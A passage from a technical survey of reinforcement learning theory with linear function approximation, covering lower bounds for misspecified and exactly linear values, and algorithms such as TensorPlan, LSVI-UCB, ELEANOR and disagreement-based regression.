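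A low average error would be useful if the average were taken over the distribution of states that the best policy visits, but the learner does not know this distribution. Du and colleagues describe this difficulty as a distribution mismatch. In the tree, a single expert demonstration would resolve it by showing the path. More generally, they note that if the expert's policy is linear in the features, a learner that copies it needs only polynomially many samples.

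Transitions are known and deterministic when a language model writes a text, since each new token is appended to the text so far. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, note that learning from rewards in this setting is statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit with whole responses as actions. If the features fit exactly, as they assume, the number of reward evaluations can be polynomial in d, although the running time also depends on how likely the original model is to produce a good response.

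### Nearly linear transition probabilities

Some methods learn a model of the environment instead of values. A linear transition model assumes that the probability of moving to state s' after action a in state s is ⟨ψ(s'), φ(s, a)⟩, where ψ(s') is a vector of d numbers. If this assumption holds exactly and rewards are also linear in φ, the action-value function of every policy is linear in φ. This result does not guarantee that a nearly linear model is almost as good.

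The same tree shows that this depends on how one measures the error. Apart from the first state, every state s' has exactly one state-action pair that leads to it. Let ψ(s') be the features of that pair. The model then gives a probability of 1 for the correct pair and a number between −ε and ε for every other pair, so every entry of the model is within ε of the truth. The rewards are nearly linear for the same reason, and Du and colleagues obtain the same exponential lower bound.

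However, a model can have small errors in every entry and still be very poor as a whole. With d = 48,000 and random features, a typical error is about 0.005. The last transition has 268 million possible next states with such an error, so their absolute values add up to more than a million, whereas the true probabilities add up to 1. An expected value of the next state computed with this model could therefore be far off.

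A stronger condition limits the total variation error, which adds up the errors over all next states. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) quote a lemma for this case in *Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes*. If the total variation error and the error in the rewards are both at most ε, and each reward lies between 0 and 1, the action-value function of every policy is within 2Hε of linear. Efficient algorithms exist under this condition. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this is consistent with the tree, which satisfies only the weaker, entry-by-entry condition. The factor √d remains under the stronger condition, because a misspecified bandit is the special case with a single step.

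### Linear policies without any error

A third group of methods searches directly for a good policy. A linear policy has a weight vector for each level and takes the action with the higher score ⟨θ_h, φ(s, a)⟩. The lower bound for these methods requires no approximation error and only one feature, which is +1 for going left and −1 for going right. The policy then goes left everywhere on a level if its weight there is positive, and right if it is negative. Off the path to the reward, both actions are worth nothing, so the policy can take either. The best policy is therefore exactly linear, and the suboptimality gap on the path is 1. But the learner still has to search through 2^(H−1) combinations of left and right, each of which ends in a different state.

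Du and colleagues also give a version in which every state has exactly one best action, so the result does not depend on most states having none. Always going left gives a total reward of 1/2, and each turn to the right reduces the total by 1/(2H). They then raise the reward of one final state to 1. On each level, left is the best action in every state except possibly one. For a suitable set of features, a linear rule makes all these choices correctly with a margin, meaning that the best action's score exceeds the other's by at least a fixed amount. A learner quickly finds the policy with value 1/2. To get within 1/4 of the optimum with probability 0.9, however, it needs at least on the order of min{2^H, 2^d} trajectories, because the rewards it sees elsewhere contain no information about which state has reward 1.

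With H = 1 the task is ordinary classification, where a linear rule with a margin is easy to learn from labelled examples. In the tree, the learner gets no labels and can find out that a choice was correct only by making all the later choices correctly. Features that can express the best policy are therefore much less useful than features that can express its values. For deterministic problems with an exactly linear Q*, Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that polynomially many trajectories are enough.

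In the tree, policies lead to so many different states that no single distribution covers them well. Even if the learner could start from random final states, each would come up only once in 537 million draws on average. Policy learning can still be hard when a good covering distribution exists. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) shows that no policy learner can guarantee a number of samples polynomial in the quality of the best covering distribution, even with a generative model and a class of policies that contains every improvement of its own members. If the learner can start from a good covering distribution, the classical algorithm Policy Search by Dynamic Programming succeeds for the same kind of class.

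### Small errors at every step

The informed chooser can lose up to 2ε at each of H steps, which gives a bound of 2Hε. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2024) proves that a factor of order H is unavoidable for someone who has an approximate Q* and no other data. The proof uses a tree in which each state has two actions, and a coin toss decides which one gives a reward of ε and which gives nothing. With m choices left, Q* is mε for the rewarded action and (m − 1)ε for the other. A function that equals (m − 1/2)ε for both is within ε/2 of the truth but doesn't help to choose between them, so the chooser has to guess and loses Hε/2 on average.

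A learner that can take samples solves this tree easily by trying both actions in each state along its path. A harder version groups the levels into blocks of T and gives a reward of ε for only one state-action pair at the end of each block. With H = 300 and T = 30, the best policy collects a total reward of 10ε, and each reward is at one of about a billion pairs. A learner needs a number of samples exponential in T to lose less than order (H/T)ε. With polynomially many samples, the worst-case loss is therefore of order Hε, up to a logarithmic factor. This holds with a single feature, so the factor H is separate from the factor √d.

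The same paper shows that order Hε is achievable when Q* is within ε of a linear function with only a few nonzero weights. Its algorithm keeps a separate list of candidate weight vectors for each level and eliminates those whose predictions are inconsistent with the data. For s nonzero weights, the number of samples grows like d^s. Solving each level as a bandit, starting from the last and using each result to solve the level before, fails because the error can double at each level, growing by a factor of a billion over 30 levels. Estimating every action's reward to within less than 2ε can require trying 90% of the actions.

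### A threshold for deterministic problems

A learner can also prevent errors from adding up if the best action is clearly better than the others. Du, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems*, prove this for problems in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. They assume that Q* is within ε of a linear function with one weight vector for all levels. Other policies may have any values, and there is no simulator. Let g be the smallest suboptimality gap in any state. The algorithm stores some state-action pairs with their values, and its matrix C is the sum of φφᵀ over these pairs plus g²/16 times the identity. In each state it does the following:

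1. It computes the uncertainty φᵀC⁻¹φ of each action.
2. If the uncertainty is at most 1, it predicts the action's value by least squares.
3. Otherwise it takes the action, applies the whole procedure to the next state, and stores the value it finds.
4. It selects the action with the highest value, then follows this action and the later selections to the end, adding up the actual rewards.

The last step keeps errors from building up because the algorithm uses predictions only to rank actions and never stores them as data. If the ranking is correct, the rewards the algorithm collects add up to the exact value of the state, so the values it stores on the previous level are exact too.

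The ranking is correct if no prediction is off by more than g/2. By a determinant argument like the one for bandits, the algorithm stores at most N = 2d log₂(16/g²) pairs. Model error moves a prediction by at most ε√N, the penalty on large weights adds at most g/4, and the linear function itself can be wrong by ε. The total is at most g/2 if

g ≥ 4ε( √(2d log₂(16/g²)) + 1 ).

Under this condition, the algorithm finds an optimal policy using on the order of d log(1/g) trajectories, regardless of the horizon. For d = 100 and g = 0.5, it stores at most 1,200 pairs and tolerates an ε of up to 0.0035. A version for general function classes replaces d with the eluder dimension and also works for any number of actions. This settled a problem that Wen and Van Roy had left open in 2013.

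The tree, whose gap is 1, gives a matching lower bound. If the learner's choices matter only on the first C levels, finding a policy within 1/2 of the optimum takes on the order of 2^C trajectories when ε is of order C/√d. A polynomial number of trajectories is enough only if C grows at most logarithmically, so the largest tolerable ε is of order g/√d, up to logarithms. The lower bound holds even when the values of all policies are nearly linear, while the algorithm needs this only for Q*, so the stronger assumption hardly changes the threshold in deterministic problems.

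The constants are much further apart. With 48,000 features and a gap of 1, the algorithm needs ε to be below 0.0004. A tree with 20 levels requires about 470,000 trajectories, roughly as many as the 384,000 pairs the algorithm may store. But all levels must now share one weight vector, so their features need separate coordinates, and the tree needs an ε of about 0.3. Neither result applies when ε is between 0.0004 and about 0.3.

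The algorithm can also handle random rewards by repeating each stored action and averaging the results, which takes a number of trajectories polynomial in d, H and 1/g. Random transitions are harder to handle because the learner can no longer return to a state by repeating its actions, and following a path once does not give the exact value of its starting state.

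## Exactly linear optimal values can still be exponentially costly

If Q* is exactly linear in the features, ε is zero. In a bandit, a learner can then find a good action from the rewards of about d well-chosen actions, repeated often enough to average out the noise. This is no longer true when decisions come in sequence. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that the number of simulator queries can be at least of order

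min( e^Ω(d), 2^H ),

where Ω(d) means at least a constant times d. The bound holds even if the learner knows the features of every state-action pair in advance. Approximation error is therefore not the only source of exponential cost in reinforcement learning.

### One good article on a very long menu

In the news-site version of the construction, a visit lasts at most H steps, and the site shows one of k articles at each step. The state is the list of articles shown so far. One article, a*, makes the reader subscribe, which ends the visit and gives a reward that is larger the earlier this happens. Repeating an article also ends the visit but gives no reward. Any other choice gives no reward and leads to the next step, except at the last step, where it gives a reward of 1 with probability at most p = 2^(−H)/3.

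Each article has a vector v(a) of length one with d − 1 entries, and no two of these vectors have an inner product above 1/5 in absolute value. The lemma on nearly orthogonal vectors allows about e^((d−1)/200) such articles. The features of a choice consist of a constant for the current step and a multiple of v(a). With weights proportional to (1, v(a*)), the value of showing article a at step h is

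Q*(s, a) ≈ 2^(1−h) · ( 0.2 + σ⟨v(a), v(a*)⟩/3 ),

apart from a correction that matters only in the last few steps. The scale σ is 1 at the first step and between 1/5 and 1 afterwards.

At the first step, a* is worth 0.53 and every other article is worth between 0.13 and 0.27. A wrong first choice therefore reduces the total value by at least 0.27, even if all later choices are perfect. The values halve with each step, so at the last step the difference between a* and the rest is of order 2^(−H).

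Keeping Q* exactly linear takes some care. A wrong article pays nothing immediately, so its value must equal the value of showing a* at the next step. But the features must not depend on a*, or they would give it away. Weisz and colleagues solve this by treating every article as if it were the best one. After the site shows a in a state where its scale is σ, the scale of each remaining article a' becomes

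σ' = 0.6 + 2σ⟨v(a), v(a')⟩.

Substituting this into the formula for Q* shows that the two values agree if a' is the best article. Because the rule is the same for every article, it also works for the actual a*.

### Why this is more than a bandit problem

A planner can get information about a* only by showing a* or by collecting rewards at the last step. Until it shows a*, it sees the same transitions whichever article is best, and each last-step reward is 0 with probability at least 1 − p. After (1/p − 1)/3.5 queries, the probability that every last-step reward was 0 is still above 3/4. If the planner has also made at most k/4 queries, then at least one article that could be the best has a probability of at least 3/4 of not having been shown.

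With H = 30 and about 4,410 features, the menu has 3.7 billion articles, and p is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A planner that guarantees a loss of at most 0.07 then needs at least 259 million queries on average to choose the first article. (The corollary with the bound 2^H uses inner products of up to 1/4, for which the values shrink only by a factor of 1.5 per step. Inner products of up to 1/5 give the factor of 2.)

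In a bandit with the same vectors and exactly linear rewards, trying about d wrong articles would be enough to find a*, because each reward would give that article's inner product with v(a*). Here, the value of a wrong article contains the same information, but the planner observes only a reward of 0. It could measure the rest of the value only by continuing with a*, which it has not yet found. For wrong articles, expected reward equals Q* only at the last step, where both are too small to distinguish from zero.

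This is also the difference from the tree with approximately linear values, where the small inner products between features were model error. Here they are real differences in value, which the planner observes only as tiny differences in noisy rewards. The proof requires the long menu, since a planner could otherwise try every article at the first step. But a long menu alone does not make planning hard, because Lattimore and colleagues' method works for any number of actions if the values of all policies are linear.

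### Amplification at every step

The best general upper bound that Weisz and colleagues give comes from least-squares value iteration, a version of fitted Q-iteration that works backward from the last step and queries a near-optimal design at each one. Although Q* is exactly linear, each fit uses the next step's estimated values, and the errors in them make its target only approximately linear. Each step is therefore a misspecified bandit whose model error is the estimation error of the next step.

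Least squares can enlarge this error by a factor of up to 2 + √(2d) per step. For d = 100 the factor is 16, and over five steps it compounds to about 1.1 million. To compensate, the learner must start with extremely accurate estimates, which takes of order

H⁵ d^(H+1) / δ²

queries for a loss of at most δ. (This is the abstract's version. The detailed proposition has 2d in place of d.) For d = 100, H = 5 and δ = 0.1, the formula in the proof gives about 9 × 10²² queries.

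The √d factor from misspecified bandits therefore reappears at every step, and the error originally comes from sampling noise. The lower bound shows that some such growth is unavoidable. With smaller inner products, the values in the construction can shrink by a factor close to √d/2 per step instead of 2, but the menu is then shorter. A large gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

### A suboptimality gap and the value of a simulator

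The gap between the best action and the others is exponentially small at the end of this construction. If the gap is instead at least g in every state, a learner with a simulator can keep errors from compounding, much as the algorithm for deterministic problems does. The learner uses its estimates only to rank actions, then simulates the rest of each episode using the best ones. The total rewards have the correct average, so each fit is again an exactly linear problem with ordinary noise. Du and colleagues showed in 2019 that a number of queries polynomial in d, H and 1/g is enough.

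Without a simulator, a gap is not enough. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, constructed a problem with an exactly linear Q* and a gap of at least 1/24 in which a learner still needs exponentially many samples. It again has one best action a* among exponentially many, but the state records only the previous action, and the inner products are at most 1/6. After action a, the learner has three kinds of choice:

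- a* pays between 1/6 and 1/2 and ends the episode;
- repeating a pays 1/8 and also ends the episode;
- any other action b has a small cost, and the episode continues with probability ⟨v(a), v(b)⟩ + 1/3, which is at most 1/2.

(If the previous action was a*, repeating it is best.) The learner's probability of reaching a step now shrinks from step to step, rather than the values. If it never chooses a*, its probability of reaching the last of 30 steps is at most one in 537 million.

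The rewards at the last step are exactly linear and depend on a*. With a simulator, the learner could go directly to that step and compute the weights from as many rewards as there are features. Without a simulator, it has to get through all the earlier steps or find a* by trial and error. Finding a policy within 0.05 of the best, even with probability 0.1, then takes a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H. Wang and colleagues contrast this with problems that have few states and no features, where the known sample bounds are nearly the same with and without a simulator.

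They also give two conditions, either of which is enough for a learner without a simulator to succeed with any number of actions. The first limits how unevenly a policy's loss is spread over the states it visits, by requiring the mean squared loss to be at most a constant C times the square of the mean loss. For a policy that loses 1 in one state out of a million and nothing elsewhere, C must be at least a million. The second, hypercontractivity, similarly limits the fourth moments of linear functions of the features, and Gaussian features satisfy it. Either condition prevents large errors from concentrating in states that the data almost never include. Each condition must hold for every policy, and in the hard problem the constants are exponentially large.

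Being able to reach every state does not help by itself. Wang and colleagues can change their example so that a* leads to a state from which the learner can reach every other state, but the learner still has to find a* first.

### When there are only a few actions

Both constructions have exponentially many actions. For short menus, Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021), in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability*, gave an algorithm called TensorPlan. It assumes that V* is linear, where V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, and it only needs to run the simulator from states it has already seen. It works as follows:

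1. Among the weight vectors not yet ruled out, choose the one that predicts the highest value for the starting state.
2. In each state along a simulated run, look for an action that is consistent with these weights, meaning that its expected reward plus the predicted value of the next state equals the predicted value of the current one.
3. If no action is consistent, rule out all weight vectors that fail in this state, and start again.
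4. If enough runs finish without a failure, use these weights and follow the consistent actions.

This method is optimistic, but it checks its predictions. The chosen weights predict a value at least as high as the best policy's, because the true weights remain among the candidates. If an action is consistent at every step, the rewards along the run add up, on average, to the predicted value.

The name comes from the argument that bounds the number of failures. For each action, the mismatch is a linear function of the weights. At least one action is consistent exactly when the product of all the mismatches is zero. With A actions, this product is a linear function of (d + 1)^A products of weights, so without noise the test can fail at most that many times. For d = 10, the bound is 121 failures with two actions and 26 billion with ten. With noise, the number of queries is polynomial in (dH/δ)^A.

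With small changes, TensorPlan has the same kind of guarantee in discounted problems. For problems with neither a fixed horizon nor discounting, Weisz and colleagues prove that planning can take exponentially many queries, although their example has about 2d actions and so does not rule out efficient planning with only a few. The states are points whose d coordinates are each −1, 0 or 1, and an action changes one coordinate by 1. Every step costs 1 until the learner reaches a secret corner s*, where it can stay for free. The best policy's cost from state s is the number of steps to s*, d − ⟨s, s*⟩, which is exactly linear. But every cost before s* is the same, so the costs don't reveal which of the 2^d corners is s*. A fixed horizon would break the linearity, because the cost could not exceed the number of steps left.

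Even with a fixed horizon, planning can be hard with far fewer than exponentially many actions. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, proved that once there are at least min(d^(1/4), √H) actions, the number of queries can be exponential in that quantity. In their construction, the planner repeatedly guesses a secret corner of a cube with m coordinates. Each new guess must differ from the previous one in at least a quarter of the coordinates, and it lowers the reward still available. If all guesses fail, the final reward is 1 with an exponentially small probability. The optimal value is a polynomial of degree four in the coordinates of the secret corner, so about m⁴ features make it linear. With m = 20, the cube has about a million corners, and the construction needs roughly 160,000 features. For a model with 512 features,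 d^(1/4) is below 5, so the theorem provides little evidence that planning is hard.

The lower bound holds if Q* is linear, if V* is linear, or if both are linear in all states reachable from the start. It does not hold if both are linear in every state, reachable or not, and the learner knows all the features in advance. In that case, a polynomial number of samples is enough for any number of actions, according to a 2021 result on a family of problems called bilinear classes. Without taking any samples, the learner can discard weights that violate the equation V*(s) = max_a Q*(s, a), because it knows the features of every state.

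That advantage may be hard to get in practice. Weisz and colleagues point out that a robot's reachable states can form a complicated shape, which the features would have to encode to make the optimal values linear in every state. They extended TensorPlan to problems where Q* and V* are linear only in reachable states, and to problems with deterministic transitions and a linear Q*. They left open the case where transitions are random, there are only a few actions, and only Q* is assumed to be linear.

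### Without noise, and with limited computing time

All these difficulties disappear if both transitions and rewards are deterministic. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) proves this for an optimistic algorithm that needs no simulator. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate functions for Q* and chooses the action whose largest value across the candidates is highest. After each episode, it uses the observed rewards and transitions to compute upper and lower limits on the value of each action it took, and drops the candidates outside these limits. Every episode either earns the optimal total reward or determines the value of a state-action pair that earlier episodes left undetermined. The second outcome can occur at most d times if all steps share one weight vector, and at most dH times if each step has its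 own.

The hard problem of Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári has deterministic transitions, shared weights, and noise only in the last reward. With 4,410 features, any planner needs at least 259 million queries to solve it, whereas without the noise, Wen and Van Roy's algorithm would do worse than optimal in at most 4,410 episodes.

Optimism is safe here because the algorithm never rules out Q* when Q* is exactly linear. Wen and Van Roy warn that an incorrect generalisation can turn an optimistic estimate into a pessimistic one, which is how LinUCB fails under model error. When Q* is not in the model class, their guarantee covers only features that sort state-action pairs into groups.

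Random rewards can also make a problem computationally hard even when it doesn't require many samples. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) studied problems with two actions, deterministic transitions, and exactly linear Q* and V*. A polynomial number of samples is enough to solve these problems, but they proved that no algorithm can do so in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently.

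Their proof turns a logical puzzle into a decision process. The puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three variables each. A state is an assignment of these values, and the learner sees a clause that the assignment violates and flips one of its three variables. If the puzzle has exactly one solution, at least one of the flips brings the learner closer to it. Reaching the solution pays a large reward, while running out of time pays almost nothing on average. A learner that finds a good policy has therefore solved the puzzle. (To get from three actions to two, the proof splits each choice into two steps.)

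A year later, *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the result for three actions. Under a standard assumption about how hard such puzzles are, the running time must grow roughly exponentially in min(d^(1/4), H^(1/4)). Known algorithms take time about exponential in min(d, √H).

*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) shows that the problem can remain NP-hard even when a whole set of policies, not only the best one, has linear values. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (2026) gives a computationally efficient algorithm for the case where all policies have linear values and transitions are deterministic.

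### What has to hold besides linearity

When learning is easy, the learner can connect the rewards it observes to Q*. Without noise, it can compute exact limits on the values. With a gap and a simulator, it can determine how to continue after each action it tests. When there are few actions, it can check whether any of them is consistent with its weights. The table lists the main results for exactly linear values.

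| What is linear | Further conditions | Access | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | Exponentially many actions | Simulator | Exponential in min(d, H) |
| Q* | Constant gap | Simulator | Polynomial |
| Q* | Constant gap, exponentially many actions | Ordinary | Exponential in min(d, H) |
| Q* | Constant gap, and losses or features not concentrated in rare states | Ordinary | Polynomial |
| Q* | Deterministic transitions and rewards | Ordinary | At most dH suboptimal episodes |
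| V*, or Q* with deterministic transitions | Fixed number A of actions | Simulator, only from states already seen | Polynomial in (dH/δ)^A |
| Q*, V*, or both in reachable states | At least min(d^(1/4), √H) actions | Simulator | Exponential in min(d^(1/4), √H) |
| Q* and V* in all states | Features known in advance | Ordinary | Polynomial, but no polynomial-time algorithm unless NP = RP |

A method that works for exactly linear values may still handle model error poorly. If V* is within ε of linear, TensorPlan can guarantee a loss of order ε^(1/A), times a polynomial in d and H, with polynomially many queries. With two actions and ε = 0.0001, ε^(1/A) is 0.01, a hundred times ε. As ε shrinks, the guaranteed loss goes to zero, but its ratio to ε grows without limit. This guarantee is weaker than graceful degradation, in which the extra loss is at most ε times a polynomial in d and H.

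## Reinforcement learning methods that degrade gracefully

With general features, learning can take exponentially many samples even when Q* is exactly linear (ε = 0), so methods whose loss shrinks in proportion to ε need stronger assumptions than a nearly linear Q*. Some assume nearly linear values for all policies, or nearly linear transition probabilities. Others assume a single data distribution that covers every policy, or a Q* that depends on only a few features. The assumption determines whether the loss contains the factor √d and how errors add up over the steps of an episode.

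### Policy iteration from a core set

Lattimore and colleagues assume that the action-value function of every policy is within ε of linear, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the learner has a generative model. Their method first finds the core set of a near-optimal design for the feature vectors of all state-action pairs. Starting from any policy π, the method repeats three steps:

1. From each pair in the core set, simulate many runs that begin with that pair and then follow π, and average their discounted rewards.
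2. Fit a weight vector to these averages by least squares.
3. Replace π with the policy that takes the action with the highest prediction in each state.

The learner stores the weights and works out the new policy's action whenever a simulated run reaches a new state, so it doesn't have to compute the policy for every state in advance.

Policy iteration avoids the compounding errors of least-squares value iteration because it fits total rewards from simulated runs of the policy π. These totals average to Q^π, apart from a small error from cutting the runs short, and Q^π is assumed to be within ε of linear. Least squares still enlarges the model error in each fit, but the next fit uses fresh rewards.

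The loss follows from four facts:

1. The runs are long enough that cutting them short costs at most ε, and numerous enough that noise adds at most another ε. The averages on the core set are therefore within 2ε of Q^π.
2. Least squares on a near-optimal design then predicts Q^π to within b = ε + 3ε√(2d) for every state and action.
3. The action with the highest prediction is at most 2b worse than the best one, if π takes over afterwards. A learner that makes this mistake at every step loses at most 2b/(1 − γ) in total.
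4. If e_j is the largest loss of the policy after j rounds, exact policy iteration would reduce it to γe_j. With the mistakes included, e_{j+1} ≤ γe_j + 2b/(1 − γ).

Applying the last inequality repeatedly gives

e_j ≤ 2b/(1 − γ)² + γʲ/(1 − γ),

which is of order ε√d/(1 − γ)² once j is large enough. (The published proof has larger constants. One of its steps leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − γ), but the theorem is correct.) The number of simulated steps is of order d/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), up to logarithms, and doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

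Suppose d = 100 and γ = 0.9, so that total discounted rewards lie between 0 and 10. With the number of rounds in the theorem, the bound on the loss is about 8,800ε. At ε = 0.01 this is 88, but no policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.0011. More simulation would not make it informative at ε = 0.01, because even with exact answers and unlimited rounds the bound is about 3,000ε, or 30. At ε = 0.001 the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 8.8 out of 10, but its settings require about 2 × 10¹⁵ simulated steps for a failure probability of 1%.

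Lattimore and colleagues believe that the factor 1/(1 − γ)² cannot be improved.

### Optimism with nearly linear transitions

Without a simulator, the learner can't start runs from a core set and must find informative states by itself. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that an optimistic algorithm can do this if the environment has a nearly linear model. Rewards and transition probabilities must each be within some model error ε of linear, with the error in transition probabilities measured in total variation.

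Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, adds LinUCB's exploration bonus to least-squares value iteration. Before each episode it works backward from the last step. For step h it computes

w_h = G_h⁻¹ Σ φ(s, a) · ( r + max over a' of Q_{h+1}(s', a') )

from all past visits to that step, where r is the observed reward and s' the state that followed. It then sets

Q_h(s, a) = min{ ⟨w_h, φ(s, a)⟩ + β √( φ(s, a)ᵀ G_h⁻¹ φ(s, a) ), H },

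and during the episode it takes the action with the highest Q_h in each state.

For an exactly linear model, β is of order dH, up to logarithmic factors, while the corresponding factor in LinUCB is only √d. The larger value is needed because Q_{h+1} comes from the same episodes as the data for step h, so the proof must cover every function Q_{h+1} that the algorithm could produce.

Model error requires a larger bonus, as in a contextual bandit. In episode k, Jin and colleagues use a β of order

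dH + εH√(dk).

The factor εH arises because the fit's target includes the value of the next state, which ranges from 0 to H. An error of ε in the next-state probabilities can therefore change the target's expected value by order Hε, while an error of ε in the reward matters little. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as for the enlarged LinUCB bonus, past observations with errors of this size can shift a prediction by at most order Hε√k times its uncertainty. The remaining √d in the published β is therefore unnecessary.

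Errors at later steps pass backward without growing. Because transitions are nearly linear, the expected next value is a nearly linear function of the features for any Q_{h+1}, even one that contains bonuses and the cap at H. A mistake in Q_{h+1} therefore does not count as model error in the fit for step h, and least squares does not multiply it by √d. The overestimate at step h is at most the average overestimate at step h + 1, plus two bonuses and a term of order Hε. Over an episode these contributions add up instead of multiplying. With K episodes, the regret is of order

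√(d³H⁴K) + εdH²K,

again up to logarithms. One factor H in the second term comes from the range of the values and the other from the number of steps. With the smaller bonus, the same proof gives ε√d·H²K.

These bounds are informative only with a lot of data and a very accurate model. For d = 100 and H = 10, the first term exceeds the largest possible regret, 10K, until K reaches 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second term exceeds 10K for any K once ε is above 0.001, or above 0.01 with the smaller bonus. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Hu et al., 2022) reduces the first term to the smallest possible order, up to logarithms, but only for exactly linear models. It does this by weighting observations differently and using a bonus that depends on variance.

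### When backups stay nearly linear

LSVI-UCB needs nearly linear transitions because it applies them to functions that are not linear themselves. If an algorithm only ever uses linear value functions, a weaker condition is enough. A Bellman backup takes estimated values for one step and computes values for the step before, by adding the expected reward to the expected highest value in the next state. The inherent Bellman error is the largest distance between the backup of a linear function and the closest linear function:

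max over θ' of min over θ of max over (s, a) of | ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩ − E[ r + max over a' of ⟨θ', φ(s', a')⟩ ] |.

The weights θ and θ' must give predictions within a fixed range, and the definition uses the error at the worst step of the episode. For the rest of this discussion of backups, ε stands for this quantity.

*Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* shows that an exactly linear transition model has zero inherent Bellman error, but some problems with zero inherent Bellman error have no linear transition model. The paper also gives examples showing that zero inherent Bellman error does not imply linear values for every policy, or vice versa, so neither this online result nor the simulator result of Lattimore and colleagues generalizes the other.

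An exploration bonus is not a linear function of the features, and a small inherent Bellman error only bounds the error in backups of linear functions. If an algorithm adds bonuses state by state, errors could therefore grow exponentially with the horizon. The paper's algorithm, ELEANOR, is optimistic about the weights instead, which keeps every value function in the calculation linear. Before each episode, it chooses the weight vectors for all H steps together to maximize the predicted value of the starting state. The weights for each step must lie in an ellipsoid around the least-squares fit to the backup from the next step. The ellipsoid's radius has one term for noise, one for the penalty on large weights, and ε√k for model error.

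If all steps have d features and values lie between −1 and 1, the regret is of order

dH√K + ε√d·HK,

up to logarithms, and the paper proves a matching lower bound. The factor √d is the same as with a generative model, although the learner now has to explore. The model term appears to have one factor H less than the bound for LSVI-UCB, but the two errors measure different things. An error of ε in the transition probabilities can cause an inherent Bellman error of order Hε when values range up to H, which brings back the factor H².

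ELEANOR is mainly a result about how many samples are needed. Its joint optimisation has no known efficient solution in general, and the algorithm requires the inherent Bellman error as an input. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) gives a more practical method for deterministic transitions. When the inherent Bellman error is above zero, the method's regret has two extra terms, each proportional to this error and to the number of episodes.

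### Learning without knowing ε

LSVI-UCB with the enlarged bonus also needs ε as an input. Vial and colleagues removed this requirement by building on SupLinUCB, the bandit algorithm that sorts its data into levels of uncertainty. They use a simpler algorithm, EXPL3, to explain why SupLinUCB tolerates an unknown ε. If any available action has uncertainty above a fixed threshold t, EXPL3 takes the most uncertain action and keeps the reward for its regression. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest prediction.

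Up to factors of d, the best threshold t is close to ε. If t is much higher, exploration stops before the estimates are accurate. If t is much lower, exploration lasts about 1/t² rounds when 1/ε² would have been enough. SupLinUCB in effect runs copies of EXPL3 with thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and each copy passes the next one only the actions it can't rule out. When the copy with threshold t runs, the remaining actions differ in mean reward by only about 2t. It may still explore for 1/t² rounds, but each round adds regret of order t, so the total is only about 1/t. With n rounds and a lowest threshold of about 1/√n, exploring too long adds regret of at most order √n.

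The multi-step algorithm, Sup-LSVI-UCB, uses this scheme at every step of the backward pass, which creates two new problems. First, an action taken only for exploration may have a low estimated value, which would make its state look unattractive. The algorithm therefore gives the state the highest predicted value from the previous level, plus a bonus, to encourage further exploration there. Second, dropping actions makes the estimated values jump when the weights change slightly, which breaks the part of the LSVI-UCB proof that covers all possible functions Q_{h+1}. Rounding the estimates solves this by leaving only finitely many such functions.

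For nearly linear transitions, the regret is of order

√(d³H⁴K) + ε√d·H²K,

up to logarithms, and the algorithm does not use ε. The user can also set a tolerance that does not depend on K. The loss per episode then depends on the larger of ε and the tolerance, and memory and computing time per episode stop growing with K. The limit can be high, however. With d = 100 and a tolerance of 0.01, it corresponds to roughly 100 million stored episodes for each step, before logarithms.

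### Regression that ignores small disagreements

Changing the regression itself can remove the factor √d. Amortila and colleagues do this with disagreement-based regression, their method that compares two predictors only in the cases where they clearly disagree. For two candidate functions f and g, they compute

Σ_i 1[ |f(x_i) − g(x_i)| ≥ 3ε ] · ( (f(x_i) − y_i)² − (g(x_i) − y_i)² ),

where the first factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The estimator is the f whose worst comparison with any g is as small as possible.

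To see why this works, let g be a candidate that is within ε of the truth everywhere. Wherever f differs from g by at least 3ε, f must be wrong by at least 2ε. With enough data, f therefore has a larger loss than g on those points.

The example with 99.9% pure articles and 0.1% mixed ones shows the difference. Least squares preferred weights that were 0.90ε too high, because they fitted the pure articles better than θ did. The two predictions differ by only 0.90ε on a pure article, so the comparison ignores those cases. On the mixed article they differ by 9ε, and there the least-squares prediction is off by 10ε and that of θ by ε. The comparison now favours θ. Let C again be the largest ratio between a case's test and training probabilities. With n observations and N candidates, the squared error on the test distribution is at most

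17ε² + order C log(N)/n.

In reinforcement learning, this kind of shift occurs with every new policy, because the policy changes the distribution of states. Amortila and colleagues first treat learning from a fixed data set. They assume that the backup of every candidate function is within ε of another candidate, and that no policy visits any state-action pair more than C times as often as it appears in the data. When an existing method uses least squares, model error causes a loss of order ε√C/(1 − γ). Using the new regression instead reduces this loss to order ε/(1 − γ).

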